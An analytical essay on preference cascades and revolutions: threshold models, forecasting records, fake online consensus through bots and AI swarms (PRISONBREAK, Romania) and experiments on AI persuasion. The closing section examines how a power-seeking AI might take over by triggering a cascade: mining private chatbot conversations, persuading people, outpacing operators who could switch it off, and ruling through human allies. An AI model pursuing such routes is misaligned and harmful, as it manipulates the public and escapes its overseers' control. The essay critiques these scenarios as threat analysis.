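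In Ishikawa and Fontanari's example, a committed minority of 11 percent leads to 22 percent participation, while one of 12 percent brings in everybody. A poll of 1,000 people who all answered honestly would measure a minority of about 11 percent with a standard error of one percentage point, so it could not reliably distinguish the two cases. Reducing the error to a tenth of a point would take nearly 100,000 honest answers. The forecaster would also need to know everyone else's thresholds, which people may not know themselves.

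Chance matters much less in a population of a million. By Ishikawa and Fontanari's formula, the probability of a full cascade in a population of that size rises from 10 to 90 percent as the committed share rises from roughly 11.06 to 11.16 percent. When the committed share is exactly one ninth, about half of all very large populations stall near 25 percent participation and half reach full participation, even though their members' thresholds come from the same distribution. The formula is approximate, and Ishikawa and Fontanari's simulations still differed visibly from it at ten million people.

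Macy and Evtushenko found that slightly inconsistent behaviour also makes outcomes easier to predict, especially in large groups. At Granovetter's critical spread of thresholds, their simulated groups of 1,000 reached full participation within ten rounds, while outcomes in groups of ten were still hard to predict after a hundred rounds.

Random behaviour also made the outcome uncertain for groups with too few instigators, which now sometimes succeeded when someone unexpectedly went first. In these simulations, it never stopped a cascade that would otherwise have succeeded. That makes surprising successes easier to explain than surprising failures, at least in a model that doesn't include police.

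Publishing even a perfect forecast could make it wrong. Kuran pointed out that announcing a high revolutionary potential might start a revolution by leading people to expect more support for it, or prevent one by alerting the government. Keeping the forecast secret avoids this problem, but then nobody else can check it.

### Warning signs before a jump

Participation may take longer to recover from disturbances before the low equilibrium vanishes. If the slope of F at the equilibrium is 0.5, half of any disturbance remains after one round and a quarter after two. As the slope approaches 1, disturbances last much longer, an effect called *critical slowing down*. The last column of the table of committed minorities shows this.

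Turnout would also become more variable, because the effects of successive shocks pile up. If the slope is λ and independent shocks arrive in every round, then

variance of participation = variance of the shocks / (1 − λ²)

In this example, the variance of participation is 1.1 times that of the shocks when the minority is 5 percent, and 7.1 times when it is 11 percent. In principle, someone could detect the change without knowing any thresholds by checking whether turnout takes longer to return to normal after unusually large or small protests. Ecologists have found such signals in a lake whose food web they deliberately altered.

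Political data rarely allow the same test. Estimating how turnout varies requires many readings under slowly changing conditions, but Leipzig's crowd grew from 1,200 to 70,000 in five weeks, which gives only six Monday readings. Where fear keeps people silent, there is no turnout to measure. Turnout can also become more variable for unrelated reasons, such as inconsistent policing, and produce a false alarm.

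Events in one country can move another country's tipping point. Brummitt and colleagues modeled two countries in which the level of protest in one affects conditions in the other. With a fairly weak link, a sudden uprising in the first country lowers the second's tipping point from 0.44 to 0.27 on their scale of underlying conditions. A forecast for Egypt that was correct in December 2010 could therefore have become wrong after Ben Ali fled Tunisia in January 2011.

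In the model Brummitt and his co-authors built, uprisings can also "hop" between countries. An uprising in one country can slightly raise protest in a stable neighbour, which can be enough to tip a third country that was already close to its tipping point. They used economic and social data to estimate how close Arab countries were to tipping, and found that protests in 2010 and 2011 mostly spread locally but also seemed to skip some countries. They fitted these estimates after the uprisings, so the results are evidence about how protest spread, not a successful forecast.

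### The record of forecasting systems

Systems that forecast unrest have done best at identifying countries at risk and protests that people have already begun to plan. The Political Instability Task Force, a group of academics funded by the CIA, reported in 2010 that its model could distinguish countries heading for serious instability from stable ones with more than 80 percent accuracy, two years ahead. Because serious instability is rare, most of the warnings from a model this accurate can still be false. Suppose 4 of 160 countries are heading for a crisis and the model classifies 80 percent of each group correctly. It will flag about three of the four, along with about 31 stable countries, so only about one warning in eleven will be right.

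A system called EMBERS began forecasting protests in ten Latin American countries in November 2012, and an independent team scored its forecasts. It correctly forecast the rise and fall in incidents during Brazil's protests of June 2013. One of its methods was to search for announcements of planned protests. In Egypt, this method would have found the date of 25 January 2011, which was on Facebook, but the date was not what surprised people. It would have found nothing in Leipzig, where the protests were not announced.

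The French magazine Revue Conflits applies a similar distinction to recent youth uprisings, separating where conditions could produce unrest, when anger becomes visible, and what brings down a government. It considers only the first measurable, and only in part. Its indicators include graduate unemployment, corruption, public debt and partial political freedom. In Bangladesh, for example, 28 percent of National University graduates were out of work when the government brought back job quotas in June 2024. The article concedes that such signals are easy to find after choosing countries that have already had uprisings. Its counter-example is Egypt, which has as large a youth population as any of its main cases but has had no comparable recent uprising.

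Events in 2025 fit the distinction between unrest and collapse. Indonesians were already angry about legislators' housing allowances, which were nearly ten times Jakarta's minimum wage, when a police vehicle killed a motorcycle taxi driver during protests on 28 August. The president scrapped the allowance within three days, replaced ministers on 8 September and stayed in office. Nepal's protesters, who flew the same pirate flag from a Japanese comic as Indonesia's, brought down their prime minister within two days. A list of countries with angry, educated young people could have included both without showing which government would fall.

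In January 2026, Greg Brew correctly predicted that Iran's government would survive the protests, citing its unity and its control of the security forces. Forecasts that use these factors may be more useful than those based on crowd size. But most governments survive most protests, so one correct prediction of survival is weak evidence of skill.

### Why revolutions look predictable afterwards

*Hindsight bias* is the tendency to think, once an outcome is known, that it was easier to foresee than it was. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a little-known nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some groups different endings and told others none, then asked everyone how likely each ending had been. People who had heard an ending rated it as more likely than people who had heard none did. Kuran notes that training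 subjects to avoid the bias reduced it but did not remove it.

He attributes the bias in histories of revolution partly to two mental shortcuts. People rely on the information that comes to mind most easily, which after a revolution is the information consistent with it. They also expect causes to resemble their effects, so they look for a major cause of a major event and overlook a misjudgement or a run of accidents.

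Historians of Russia have pointed to strikes as evidence that a workers' revolution was on its way by 1917. But according to Kuran, strikes were far rarer in the last decade before the revolution than in the decade before that, and the war had produced a wave of support for the Tsar. Other writers have traced Iran's revolution to disappointment over falling oil revenues. Kuran objects that the economic shocks of the 1970s also hurt many people in Turkey, Brazil and India, which had no revolution.

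The best protection against hindsight is evidence that people recorded before they knew the outcome. Tocqueville relied almost entirely on minutes, instructions to deputies and confidential files from before 1789, because he found that French people of all backgrounds had tried to conceal what they used to think. Forecasters can guard against it by publishing dated probabilities in advance, including for countries where they expect nothing to happen.

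Because of hindsight bias, a convincing explanation of a revolution afterwards is poor evidence that anyone could have predicted it. The bias doesn't prove that revolutions are unpredictable, though, since people can also exaggerate how foreseeable a likely event was.

### Hidden preferences in democracies

Project Syndicate's *The Politics of Revolutionary Surprise* (2011) argues that unforeseen uprisings are possible wherever repression keeps people from expressing their political preferences openly. This suggests that democracies should have fewer of them. Secret ballots give everyone a regular count of private preferences, and free polls track changes between elections. People who have misjudged their neighbours' views find out at the next election, usually long before discontent has had decades to build.

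Social disapproval can still keep some views hidden. In *The Normalization of the Radical Right* (2024), the political scientist Vicente Valentim argues that many European voters held radical-right views long before they were willing to express them. Because these voters kept quiet, politicians underestimated support for such views, and capable candidates avoided radical-right parties, which could damage their careers. Once a party did unexpectedly well, voters became more open about supporting it and better candidates came forward. Support could then grow quickly without much change in private opinion.

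In some of his work, Valentim measures preference falsification by comparing election results with survey answers. If 6 percent of voters choose a party but only 4 percent of survey respondents admit to having done so, some of its voters are probably hiding their choice. He compared radical-right parties that narrowly reached the vote share required to enter parliament with others that narrowly missed it. Voters were more willing to admit supporting the parties that got in. The two groups of parties were almost equally popular, so this is good evidence that winning seats made support more acceptable. It is weaker evidence about how much of the parties' later growth came from hidden support, because opinions on immigration and other issues may have changed too.

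Even a fast rise of this kind usually takes several elections. The Portuguese party Chega won 1.3 percent of the vote in 2019, 7.2 percent in 2022, 18.1 percent in 2024 and 22.8 percent in 2025. Unlike Honecker and Mubarak, its opponents had an official count at each stage and years to respond.

Voters can also move together without hiding anything, because few want to waste a vote on a candidate who can't win. The French Socialist Benoît Hamon polled at around 15 percent after winning his party's nomination in January 2017, but many left-wing voters moved to candidates with better prospects, and he finished with 6.4 percent in April. A secret ballot doesn't prevent this kind of cascade, which depends on what voters expect others to do, not on who is watching. Published polls may speed it up, but they also let everyone see it happening.

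## Faking mass support with AI

The left-wing voters who deserted Benoît Hamon in 2017 were responding to real polls, but someone could try to start a similar shift with fake evidence. *Synthetic consensus* is the false appearance of wide agreement that an operator creates by running many fake or automated accounts. In Kuran's terms, the operator is trying to raise expected support without changing anyone's private preferences, as the false rumour of written complaints did in the office.

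As with a rumour in Kuran's model, the same fake support could lead a whole country to join in or fade without lasting effect, depending on where the tipping point is. The operator can't tell beforehand which will happen.

Governments can also use synthetic consensus, because fake support for a ruler makes opponents feel alone. Sokolova's *Bots On Russian Social Media* describes bots and trolls as tools for distorting people's picture of Russia's "imagined majority".

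A fake crowd may also change some private preferences, since people treat agreement as evidence. It does so by making a view look popular, unlike a chatbot that argues with one person at a time.

### The warning about AI swarms

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues argue in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Science, 2026) that AI could make synthetic consensus much more convincing. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying their wording, adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can work on several platforms. Older bot networks were easier to detect because they tended to repeat the same message on a fixed schedule.

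Their central argument is that agreement is stronger evidence when people reach their views independently. Suppose three people, each right 70 percent of the time, all say that a government is corrupt, and honesty and corruption were equally likely beforehand. If they reached their views separately, the chance that they are right is 0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³), or 93 percent. If one person runs all three accounts, the chance is only 70 percent. A swarm could place agents in communities with little connection to one another, so that people on opposite sides of politics appear to have reached the same view separately.

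The article collects earlier evidence and reports no new experiment. Language models have already changed deeply held beliefs in laboratory settings, and deepfakes appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. But the article gives no example of a swarm that changed how a population behaved. Schroeder and his co-authors call the harms they describe "conditional claims", which depend on how platforms, media and governments respond. They also suggest that swarms might tip social norms, citing the naming game, in which the players had almost nothing at stake.

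The best-measured operation in the article is the one Russia's Internet Research Agency ran on Twitter in 2016, using human staff to operate fake accounts. Only 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues see this as an example of the limits on human operators, which AI could help to overcome. AI makes posts cheaper to write, but the Russian posts mostly failed to reach people, and producing more of them would not necessarily have fixed that. Schroeder and colleagues' warning about AI is more plausible if agents can also learn how to get into the communities they want to influence.

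### How a few bots can win in a simulation

In 2019 Björn Ross and colleagues at the University of Duisburg-Essen simulated a network of 1,000 people split evenly over a controversial question. Without bots, each side came to dominate the discussion half the time, according to The Star's *How social bots tip the scales in public debate on social media* (2019). When bots made up 2 to 4 percent of the network, the side they supported dominated about two-thirds of the time.

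The model uses the "spiral of silence", a theory that people speak less when they think they are in the minority, which makes their side look even smaller. Cabrera, Ross and colleagues (2021), in *The influence of community structure on opinion expression*, set out the rules. Nobody ever changes their opinion. In each round, a person compares the contacts who openly agree with them and those who openly disagree:

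opinion climate = (agree − disagree) / (agree + disagree)

A positive result raises the person's confidence and a negative one lowers it. They speak only while their confidence exceeds their willingness to self-censor, a fixed personal trait.

Suppose four of Hana's ten contacts openly agree with her, four openly disagree and two are silent. The climate is zero, so her confidence holds steady. Two bots then join her contacts and disagree with her, and the climate falls to (4 − 6) / 10, or −0.2. If nothing else changes, she loses confidence every round until she stops speaking. Her friend Emil shares her opinion and had also been hearing four people on each side. Once Hana goes silent, he hears three allies and four opponents, a climate of −0.14, so he begins to lose confidence too, although no bot has contacted him.

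Several of the model's assumptions make the bots powerful. People ignore silent contacts, so Hana can't guess that two quiet contacts might agree with her. Confidence can fall to zero, and practically everyone then stops talking, so the model has no diehards who keep speaking whatever they hear. Nobody suspects that a contact is a bot.

The bots silenced a side that made up about half the population, not a large majority. Cabrera and colleagues also tested a version without bots, and its results were most sensitive to how evenly the population was split. As the split became less even, the smaller side found it harder to keep speaking, and once its share fell below about 30 percent, it went almost completely silent. A few bots may therefore be able to decide a close contest but not a lopsided one. Dividing the network into more and smaller communities also made it less likely that one side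 would fall silent everywhere. A swarm working across many communities might remove some of that protection, but these simulations did not test one.

*The strength of weak bots* (Keijzer and Mäs, 2021) models persuasion instead of silence. It places 144 simulated people in a ring, connects each to the 12 nearest, and gives everyone three beliefs. When one person tells another about a belief, the chance that the listener adopts it equals the share of beliefs the two already have in common. A single bot has one belief that nobody else starts with, and its beliefs never change.

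The bot spread this belief furthest when it had few contacts and seldom posted. On a straight-line estimate from the results, raising the share of people connected to the bot from 5 to 95 percent reduced the share who ended up with its belief by about 17 percentage points. An equal rise in how often the bot posted reduced it by about 21 points. An insistent bot quickly makes its contacts so different from their friends that the friends stop listening to them. With a quieter bot, people pick up one of its beliefs while keeping others they share with their friends, so they can pass it on.

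"Weak" and "strong" are relative here, because even the busiest and best-connected bots converted more than half the population on average. People in this model resist only those who differ from them, and they have no reason to fear what will happen to them for holding a belief. Keijzer and Mäs also measured the outcome only after beliefs had stopped changing, however long that took. Their result is a reason not to judge a bot's influence by its number of contacts, but it reveals little about how to fake a majority before an uprising, which requires many voices at about the same time.

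### When Twitter removed a president's bots

Some of the best real-world evidence on fake support comes from a case where it disappeared. On 31 October 2013, Twitter unexpectedly closed thousands of automated accounts that had been retweeting Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. *Perceived Popularity and Online Political Dissent* (Morales, 2019) studied more than 200,000 tweets from the six months around that date.

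After the closure, the number of tweets mentioning Maduro rose by an estimated 33 percent, and critical messages increased more than others. Likes for opposition leaders' tweets rose by 21 percent compared with likes for government leaders' tweets. The spiral of silence predicts these changes if the bots had made Maduro look more popular and his critics more cautious.

The study concerns one event, and other political news in those months may have contributed to the result. It also measures what people said online, where criticizing takes much less courage than marching. Still, the study suggests that cheap automation could make people quieter years before modern language models. The bots in this case supported a ruler. An operator who wanted to bring one down would have to persuade people to take a risk, which is harder than giving them another reason to avoid it.

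### PRISONBREAK and the Evin Prison video

In June 2025, during a twelve-day war between Israel and Iran, somebody tried to do this. In *We Say You Want a Revolution*, Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues (2025) identified a network of more than 50 fake accounts on X (formerly Twitter), which they named PRISONBREAK, that urged Iranians to overthrow their government. Nearly all the accounts were created in 2023, but 99.5 percent of their posts came after the start of January 2025.

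Israel began bombing on 13 June, and the accounts shared images of supposed unrest the same day. Two days later they told people to withdraw their money from cash machines and posted videos of queues; the videos showed signs of AI generation. From 20 June they encouraged Iranians to shout "Death to Khamenei" from their balconies at eight each evening, an established form of protest. Some of their videos of neighbourhoods doing this were copies of videos that unrelated accounts had posted days earlier. They also circulated an invented BBC Persian headline about high-ranking officials leaving the country one after another, which, like the radio announcements in a coup, presented the government as already losing.

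On 23 June Israeli aircraft struck Evin Prison in Tehran, which holds many political prisoners, between 11:17 and 12:18. At 12:05, during the strikes, one of the accounts posted an AI-generated video of the prison entrance being hit. Several international news outlets republished it as real before BBC Persian exposed it as fake. From 12:36 the accounts told people in Tehran that the area was safe and urged them to free the prisoners. No crowd did so, and Iranian security forces took control of the prison that afternoon.

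| Content | Measured reach |
|---|---|
| Videos of evening chants, 20–22 June | 20,000 to 60,000 views each |
| One call to free the Evin prisoners, with a video | 46,000 views and over 3,500 likes |
| Other calls to free the prisoners | Very few views and almost no response from real users |
| Protest song with AI-made images of three Iranian singers, August | 466 views on YouTube by the time of the report |

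Even these figures may exaggerate how many Iranians saw the posts. The operators shared them in large groups on X, including one whose members promised to follow one another, and may have paid for promotion. A view could have come from someone in Tehran, an Iranian living abroad or another fake account.

Fittarelli and colleagues think an Israeli government agency or a contractor working closely with it most likely ran the network, mainly because the operators seem to have known about the prison strike in advance. They consider American involvement less likely but possible, and say they cannot attribute the operation conclusively.

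The investigation found no evidence that the posts brought anyone onto the streets. Large protests broke out in Iran that December, after the report appeared, but they began over a collapsing currency. The posts may have deepened some people's anger, but nobody measured this. The clearest success was with journalists, who gave the Evin video a much larger audience than the accounts could have reached on their own.

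PRISONBREAK was also not a swarm as the Science article defines it. Its accounts posted mostly during normal working hours and from desktop computers, as a team of human employees would. It therefore tested AI-made content on a small scale, not thousands of agents adapting on their own.

### Romania's annulled election

Călin Georgescu, a little-known far-right candidate, unexpectedly won the first round of Romania's presidential election in November 2024. According to declassified intelligence documents described by VSquare, his support had risen from 5 to 23 percent in three weeks, and more than 25,000 accounts had taken part in a coordinated TikTok campaign for him. DFRLab's *Rise of unknown Romanian presidential candidate preceded by Telegram and TikTok engagement* (2024) traces part of his rise to a network of Telegram channels and puts his total TikTok views at 1.4 billion, more than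 70 for every resident of Romania.

The Constitutional Court annulled the result two days before the run-off. According to the Wilson Center's *In Search of Russia’s Digital Trace in Romania’s Political Crisis*, the court cited undisclosed use of digital technology and AI in the campaign, as well as violations attributed to "state actors", which other Romanian authorities identified as Russia.

There is good evidence of fake activity. In late November, monitors reported 47 suspicious accounts to TikTok, which removed 41 (Democracy Reporting International, *Skirting the Rules*). That month TikTok also found a network of 78 accounts supporting Georgescu, along with 12 supporting a rival, Mircea Geoană (bne IntelliNews, *TikTok reports intense fraudulent activity related to elections in Romania*). In December it found 27,217 accounts that promoted Georgescu and a nationalist party, AUR. These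 accounts posted comments instead of videos and had about three followers each. TikTok (2024) concluded that somebody had paid a company selling fake engagement to post the comments, but did not know who.

That finding appears to conflict with TikTok's earlier statement to the European Commission, on 7 December, that it had "not found, nor been presented with, any evidence" of a network of 25,000 accounts associated with Georgescu's campaign. The House Judiciary Committee's *The Foreign Censorship Threat Part II* (2026), a Republican staff report that strongly criticizes European regulation, quotes the statement. Both could be true, because accounts can promote a candidate without his campaign arranging it. The large network therefore proves coordination, but not Russian control or Georgescu's involvement.

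The funding of the wider campaign is also disputed. The House Judiciary Committee cites media reports, based on evidence from Romania's tax authority, that another Romanian party funded it. VSquare reports that prosecutors have charged an alleged sponsor, Bogdan Peșchir, with 265 counts of bribing voters. The charges against Georgescu do not concern the TikTok campaign.

None of this shows how many votes the fake accounts changed. The intelligence claim that the campaign caused Georgescu's rise is an inference from the campaign's size and the speed of the rise. Fake comments might have led TikTok's algorithm to show his videos to more people, or made him look like a serious contender. But the campaign also used real activists and paid influencers, who could have won votes without the fake accounts, and some voters may have supported his views for years. Separating these influences would require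 comparing similar voters who saw different amounts of the fake activity.

Fear of exposure can't explain the votes, because the ballot was secret. If the fake support mattered, it was probably by drawing attention to Georgescu, persuading people to back him or convincing them that he could win. The Romanian case also doesn't show what modern AI adds, because a vendor could have posted short comments from thousands of accounts with much older software.

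### Do people still believe in online crowds?

People who expect fakes will discount what they see online. If anyone can create 10,000 fake supporters for almost nothing, 10,000 supportive posts are very weak evidence of support. The Leipzig marchers of 9 October 1989 were so convincing because they put themselves at risk, and a fake account involves no such risk.

Discounting the posts doesn't show people how much support is real, however, because they don't know how many posts are fake, as with the paid marchers outside Irena's hospital. If they ignore every post, they also ignore real dissidents. A government that fears an uprising might be content with that, since its opponents could no longer find out online how many people agree with them. Fake posts may therefore be better at preventing a cascade than at starting one.

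AI can produce a video of a crowd in a square, but it is much harder to fool people who live nearby, because they can look out of the window. Anyone in Tehran who believed the videos of evening chants could listen for them at eight o'clock. If they heard nothing, they might conclude that the opposition was even weaker than they had thought. Fifty people who arrived at a prison expecting 5,000 could conclude the same.

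A false report only needs to be believed until it brings out enough real people, as the reports in Prague and East Berlin did in 1989. But both reports came from broadcasters that people already trusted, and both reached populations with a lot of hidden discontent. PRISONBREAK had to use the BBC's name because its own accounts had no such reputation. Schroeder and colleagues warn that an operator who spent years building trusted accounts would be more dangerous, though investigators would also have longer to find the accounts as their influence grew.

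Exposure can damage the side the fakes were meant to help, because people may then doubt its real supporters too. It also gives a government an excuse to dismiss real opponents as foreign agents, as Iran's government did in January 2026. But an operator who only wants to spread distrust may welcome exposure, because it leaves people unsure which accounts are real.

### Defences and their costs

Schroeder and colleagues propose that platforms continuously look for signs that one operator is controlling many accounts, and that outsiders audit the results. Platforms would then not have to decide which opinions are true. But real movements also produce sudden bursts of similar posts. If a detector wrongly flagged 1 percent of a movement's million genuine supporters, it would flag 10,000 real people, possibly just as they first dared to speak. Detection based on the volume of posts might also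 miss the quiet bots that were most effective in Keijzer and Mäs's simulations.

Requiring stronger proof that an account belongs to a real person would make fake crowds more expensive to create, but it could also endanger dissidents who need to hide their names from their governments. The Science article therefore suggests letting people verify that they are human and still post anonymously. That would help only where people trusted the verifier, and criminals could still hijack verified accounts.

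Other proposals include optional labels on posts that probably come from swarms, limits on the trade in fake engagement, and an international network of researchers who would publish verified incident reports. Such limits would have been directly relevant in Romania, where a vendor supplied the largest network. The article also considers clearly labelled AI agents that would answer false claims, but calls this perhaps the most dangerous of its proposals, because a government could use such agents to suppress dissent.

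Platforms have acted unevenly so far. TikTok removed most of the accounts that monitors reported in Romania, but the practice continued. Before the repeat election in May 2025, Democracy Reporting International's *323 murky accounts and one denied candidacy* counted 323 suspicious accounts in five weeks. Two weeks after the PRISONBREAK researchers sent X their list of accounts, X had not replied. The researchers also complained that platforms restrict the data outsiders need to identify an operator. One explanation for slow action, from Schroeder and his co-authors, is that fake accounts can inflate the activity figures on which platforms earn money.

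Reliable measures of public opinion could protect people even if some fakes escape detection. Someone who has seen a trustworthy poll has less reason to estimate a party's support from the comments under a video. This protection is weakest where a government forbids honest polls and in the last days of a campaign, when support may be changing faster than pollsters can measure it.

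## Could an AI take power by setting off a cascade?

An AI system seeking power, or a small group using one, might try to start a preference cascade instead of using force. The argument that this could work has six premises:

1. Enough people secretly want a change, or the AI can persuade them to want one.
2. The AI can judge better than others when a society is close to its tipping point.
3. The AI can raise expected support for its side.
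4. The cascade moves faster than any response to it.
5. Soldiers, police and officials change sides, or their choice makes no difference.
6. The power that the old rulers lose goes to the AI or its allies.

All six have to hold, so someone could find each of them fairly plausible and still doubt the conclusion. If each had an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all six hold would be 26 percent. At 50 percent each, it would be less than 2 percent.

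How demanding the premises are depends on what the AI is trying to do.

| Goal | Private support needed | Whose behaviour has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Toppling a government | Many people who want it gone | Crowds, then soldiers and officials |
| Winning open acceptance of AI rule | Many people who want an AI in charge, or will put up with one | Voters, officials and the AI's developers |
| Turning a few key insiders | Almost none | A handful of executives, ministers or officers |

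The uprisings of 1989 and 2011 are evidence only about toppling governments. The crowds in Leipzig and Cairo wanted their rulers gone, but did not have to agree on who should replace them.

### How far AI can change private preferences

List experiments suggest that hidden discontent with governments exists but is seldom close to unanimous. They measured support for human rulers, so they can't show how many people would secretly prefer an AI. An AI trying to rule openly would probably have to win most of its support by persuasion.

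*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by an average of 8.3 points compared with a control group, and models told to provide facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions would move it by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start.

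Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average. Persuasion depended much more on how many factual claims the model made, whether or not they were true. In the most persuasive conditions, about 30 percent of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average.

The advantage of using AI depends on how much more persuasive it is than human campaigners. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models available up to early 2026 with several kinds of human persuader, including debaters, four of whom were world champions. The best-performing humans could win up to £1,000. The people being persuaded did not know whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

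| Persuader | Average shift in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The AI's main advantage was speed. It wrote replies of 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The AI was also better than people at changing behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity, and the AI raised donations by 21 pence per person, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers.

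Most of the effect on opinions faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 of the participants, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

Kuran's model gives a rough idea of what such shifts might do. In the invented example, Nadia's threshold was 35 percent, and it falls by half a point for every point her private preference moves towards the opposition. A shift of 12.9 points would lower it to about 28.5 percent, and a shift of 1.9 points to about 34 percent. These numbers overstate the AI's likely effect, because changing someone's view of a policy is probably easier than changing which government they want.

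The effect on the whole population would be smaller still, because only some people would have such a conversation. If one adult in ten did, the shift in average opinion would be 1.3 points at first and 0.2 points several months later. The participants were paid, and their conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Without pay, few people may want to spend that long arguing about politics with a chatbot, although regular users might have many shorter conversations. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or increase it.

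A small lasting shift in opinion could still set off a cascade in a society that was already close to one. But a rumour or a rise in food prices could do the same, so the AI would need to recognise when a society was in that state more than it would need to persuade anyone.

### Looking for a tipping point in private conversations

Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, and some discuss politics. They may tell a chatbot things they would hide from a pollster or a neighbour. An AI with access to these conversations could estimate private preferences from a far larger sample than any survey has, and track how those preferences change from day to day.

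A larger sample reduces chance error but not bias. In Ishikawa and Fontanari's model, a full cascade needs a committed minority of just over 11 percent. Suppose half of a country uses a chatbot, and 12 percent of users but only 10 percent of non-users belong to the committed minority, so the national share is 11 percent. An AI that studied a million users would estimate the national share at 12 percent, with a chance error of only about 0.03 points, and would wrongly expect a full cascade.

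The AI could correct for this if it knew how users differed from everyone else, but it would need separate evidence about people who don't use it. Users who suspect their government reads their conversations may also hide their views from the chatbot. And the AI can't tell from someone's complaints about a government how many others she would need to see protesting before she joined them.

The AI might not need to predict the right moment if it could keep trying. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an online essay about how an AI might take over a country, suggests backing many human allies at once and concentrating on those who make progress. Ten independent attempts, each with a 7 percent chance of success, would have about an even chance of producing at least one success. Real attempts would not be independent, because each failure would give a government names to arrest and methods to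 look for. The AI might also not get another attempt if its developers discovered one.

### Why private messages may not bring out a crowd

An AI could try to use fake accounts to make people expect wider support, though such accounts have so far had little success in bringing people onto the streets. A popular chatbot could also tell its users that most people agree with them.

A user who hears privately that most of her neighbours oppose the government might become more confident, but this would not create common knowledge, because she wouldn't know whether they had heard it too. The radio drama in Mexico had the same weakness when people heard it alone at home.

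A chatbot's answer would work more like a broadcast if everyone knew that everyone else consulted the same system. The answer would also be easy to check, because journalists and rival companies could ask the same question and publish the reply. An operator could make checking harder by giving different people different answers, but users would then have less reason to think others had received the same answer.

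Expecting more support does not always lead people to protest, and it seems to have kept some of the Hong Kong students at home. An AI would have to know whether a claim about the level of support would encourage or discourage people before it risked its credibility by making one.

### Would anyone have time to respond?

The final phase of the uprisings discussed earlier lasted from one day in Nepal to about 16 months in Iran. Many governments would struggle to respond within days, especially if their officials were waiting to see who would win.

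The long build-up may be easier to detect when an AI does the persuading. Discontent that people share at home leaves little evidence, but companies usually keep records of conversations with their chatbots. A developer could search those records for signs that its chatbot was pushing users towards one political side. This would only help if the developer chose to look and was willing to act against a popular product.

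Open models, which anyone can download and run, would leave no such records with the developer. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues built a model to predict which replies would change people's minds, and used it to choose the replies of a small open model. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, about the same as that of a much larger commercial system of the time. A group with modest resources could therefore use persuasive AI without any company's permission, though it would still have to get people to talk to the AI.

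Unlike a crowd, an AI that acts on its own also has operators who may be able to switch it off. A cascade in its favour would have to make that politically impossible before a few people in a company or a government decided to do it, and they could act without waiting for public opinion to change.

### Soldiers who might refuse, and machines that would not

The twenty officers in the earlier example already wanted the president gone, so an AI would have needed to convince each of them that the others were about to refuse. Being good at turning officers against him would not have helped. An AI with access to their messages might be better than human plotters at convincing them, since it could approach many officers at once. But any officer it approached might report it to the president.

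AI could make the officers' choice irrelevant by replacing them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that people seizing power have always needed many others to cooperate, and that AI able to do the work of soldiers and officials could remove that need.

Protesters facing automated forces that obeyed the government would have no soldiers to win over, so even a crowd of millions might fail. If an AI controlled those forces itself, it would have little need of a crowd. A cascade is therefore most useful to an AI while governments still rely on human soldiers, but those soldiers could also refuse to serve the AI.

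### Who gains when a government falls

The people who start an uprising often lose the struggle for power that follows. In Iran, writers, lawyers and students were among the first to criticise the Shah openly in 1977. After the Shah fell, Khomeini appointed the moderate Mehdi Bazargan to lead a provisional government. Bazargan resigned within nine months, when Khomeini backed the militants who had seized the American embassy. In 1981 the clergy and their allies removed the country's first elected president and took full control. They had mosques in every town, a leader with enormous authority and a new armed force, the Revolutionary Guards, while their liberal and leftist rivals had nothing comparable.

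The young activists who planned Egypt's first protest in January 2011 did even worse. The Muslim Brotherhood, which had not backed that protest, had decades of experience and members throughout the country. Its party and allies won nearly half the seats in the next parliamentary election, and its candidate, Mohamed Morsi, won the presidency in 2012. The army removed him a year later. By the end of 2013, Ahmed Maher, who had helped plan the protest, was in prison.

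Power does not always pass to latecomers. In Poland, Solidarity had led the opposition for years before one of its advisers formed a government in 1989. But Solidarity also had an organisation. In all three countries, the winners already had people who would act together once the old rulers were gone, and some of them were armed. An AI that could set off a cascade but had no such organisation might bring a general to power instead.

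*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suggests that an AI could get around this difficulty by helping ambitious people to power and ruling through them, instead of seeking office itself. The essay points to Lenin, who failed for years before war gave him an opportunity, and argues that an AI could wait too. The comparison is a good one, because Lenin's party did not need to start the revolution in order to take power. Lenin was in Zurich when crowds brought down the Tsar, and his small but disciplined party seized power about eight months later.

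Lenin's success is poor evidence of how often such plans work, since most people with similar ambitions have been forgotten. The essay concedes that most of them fail, but argues that greater intelligence reduces the need for luck. This may be true of planning and recruitment, but intelligence gives less protection against bad luck, such as a war that ends too soon or a rival who happens to command the only loyal regiment in the capital.

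The AI would also have to keep control of its allies after they won. A president with an army needs an adviser much less than a candidate does, and might start to see a powerful AI as a rival. According to the essay, surveillance will probably make it easier for future dictators to control their subordinates. That would help the AI only if it ran the surveillance and could not be replaced by the president.

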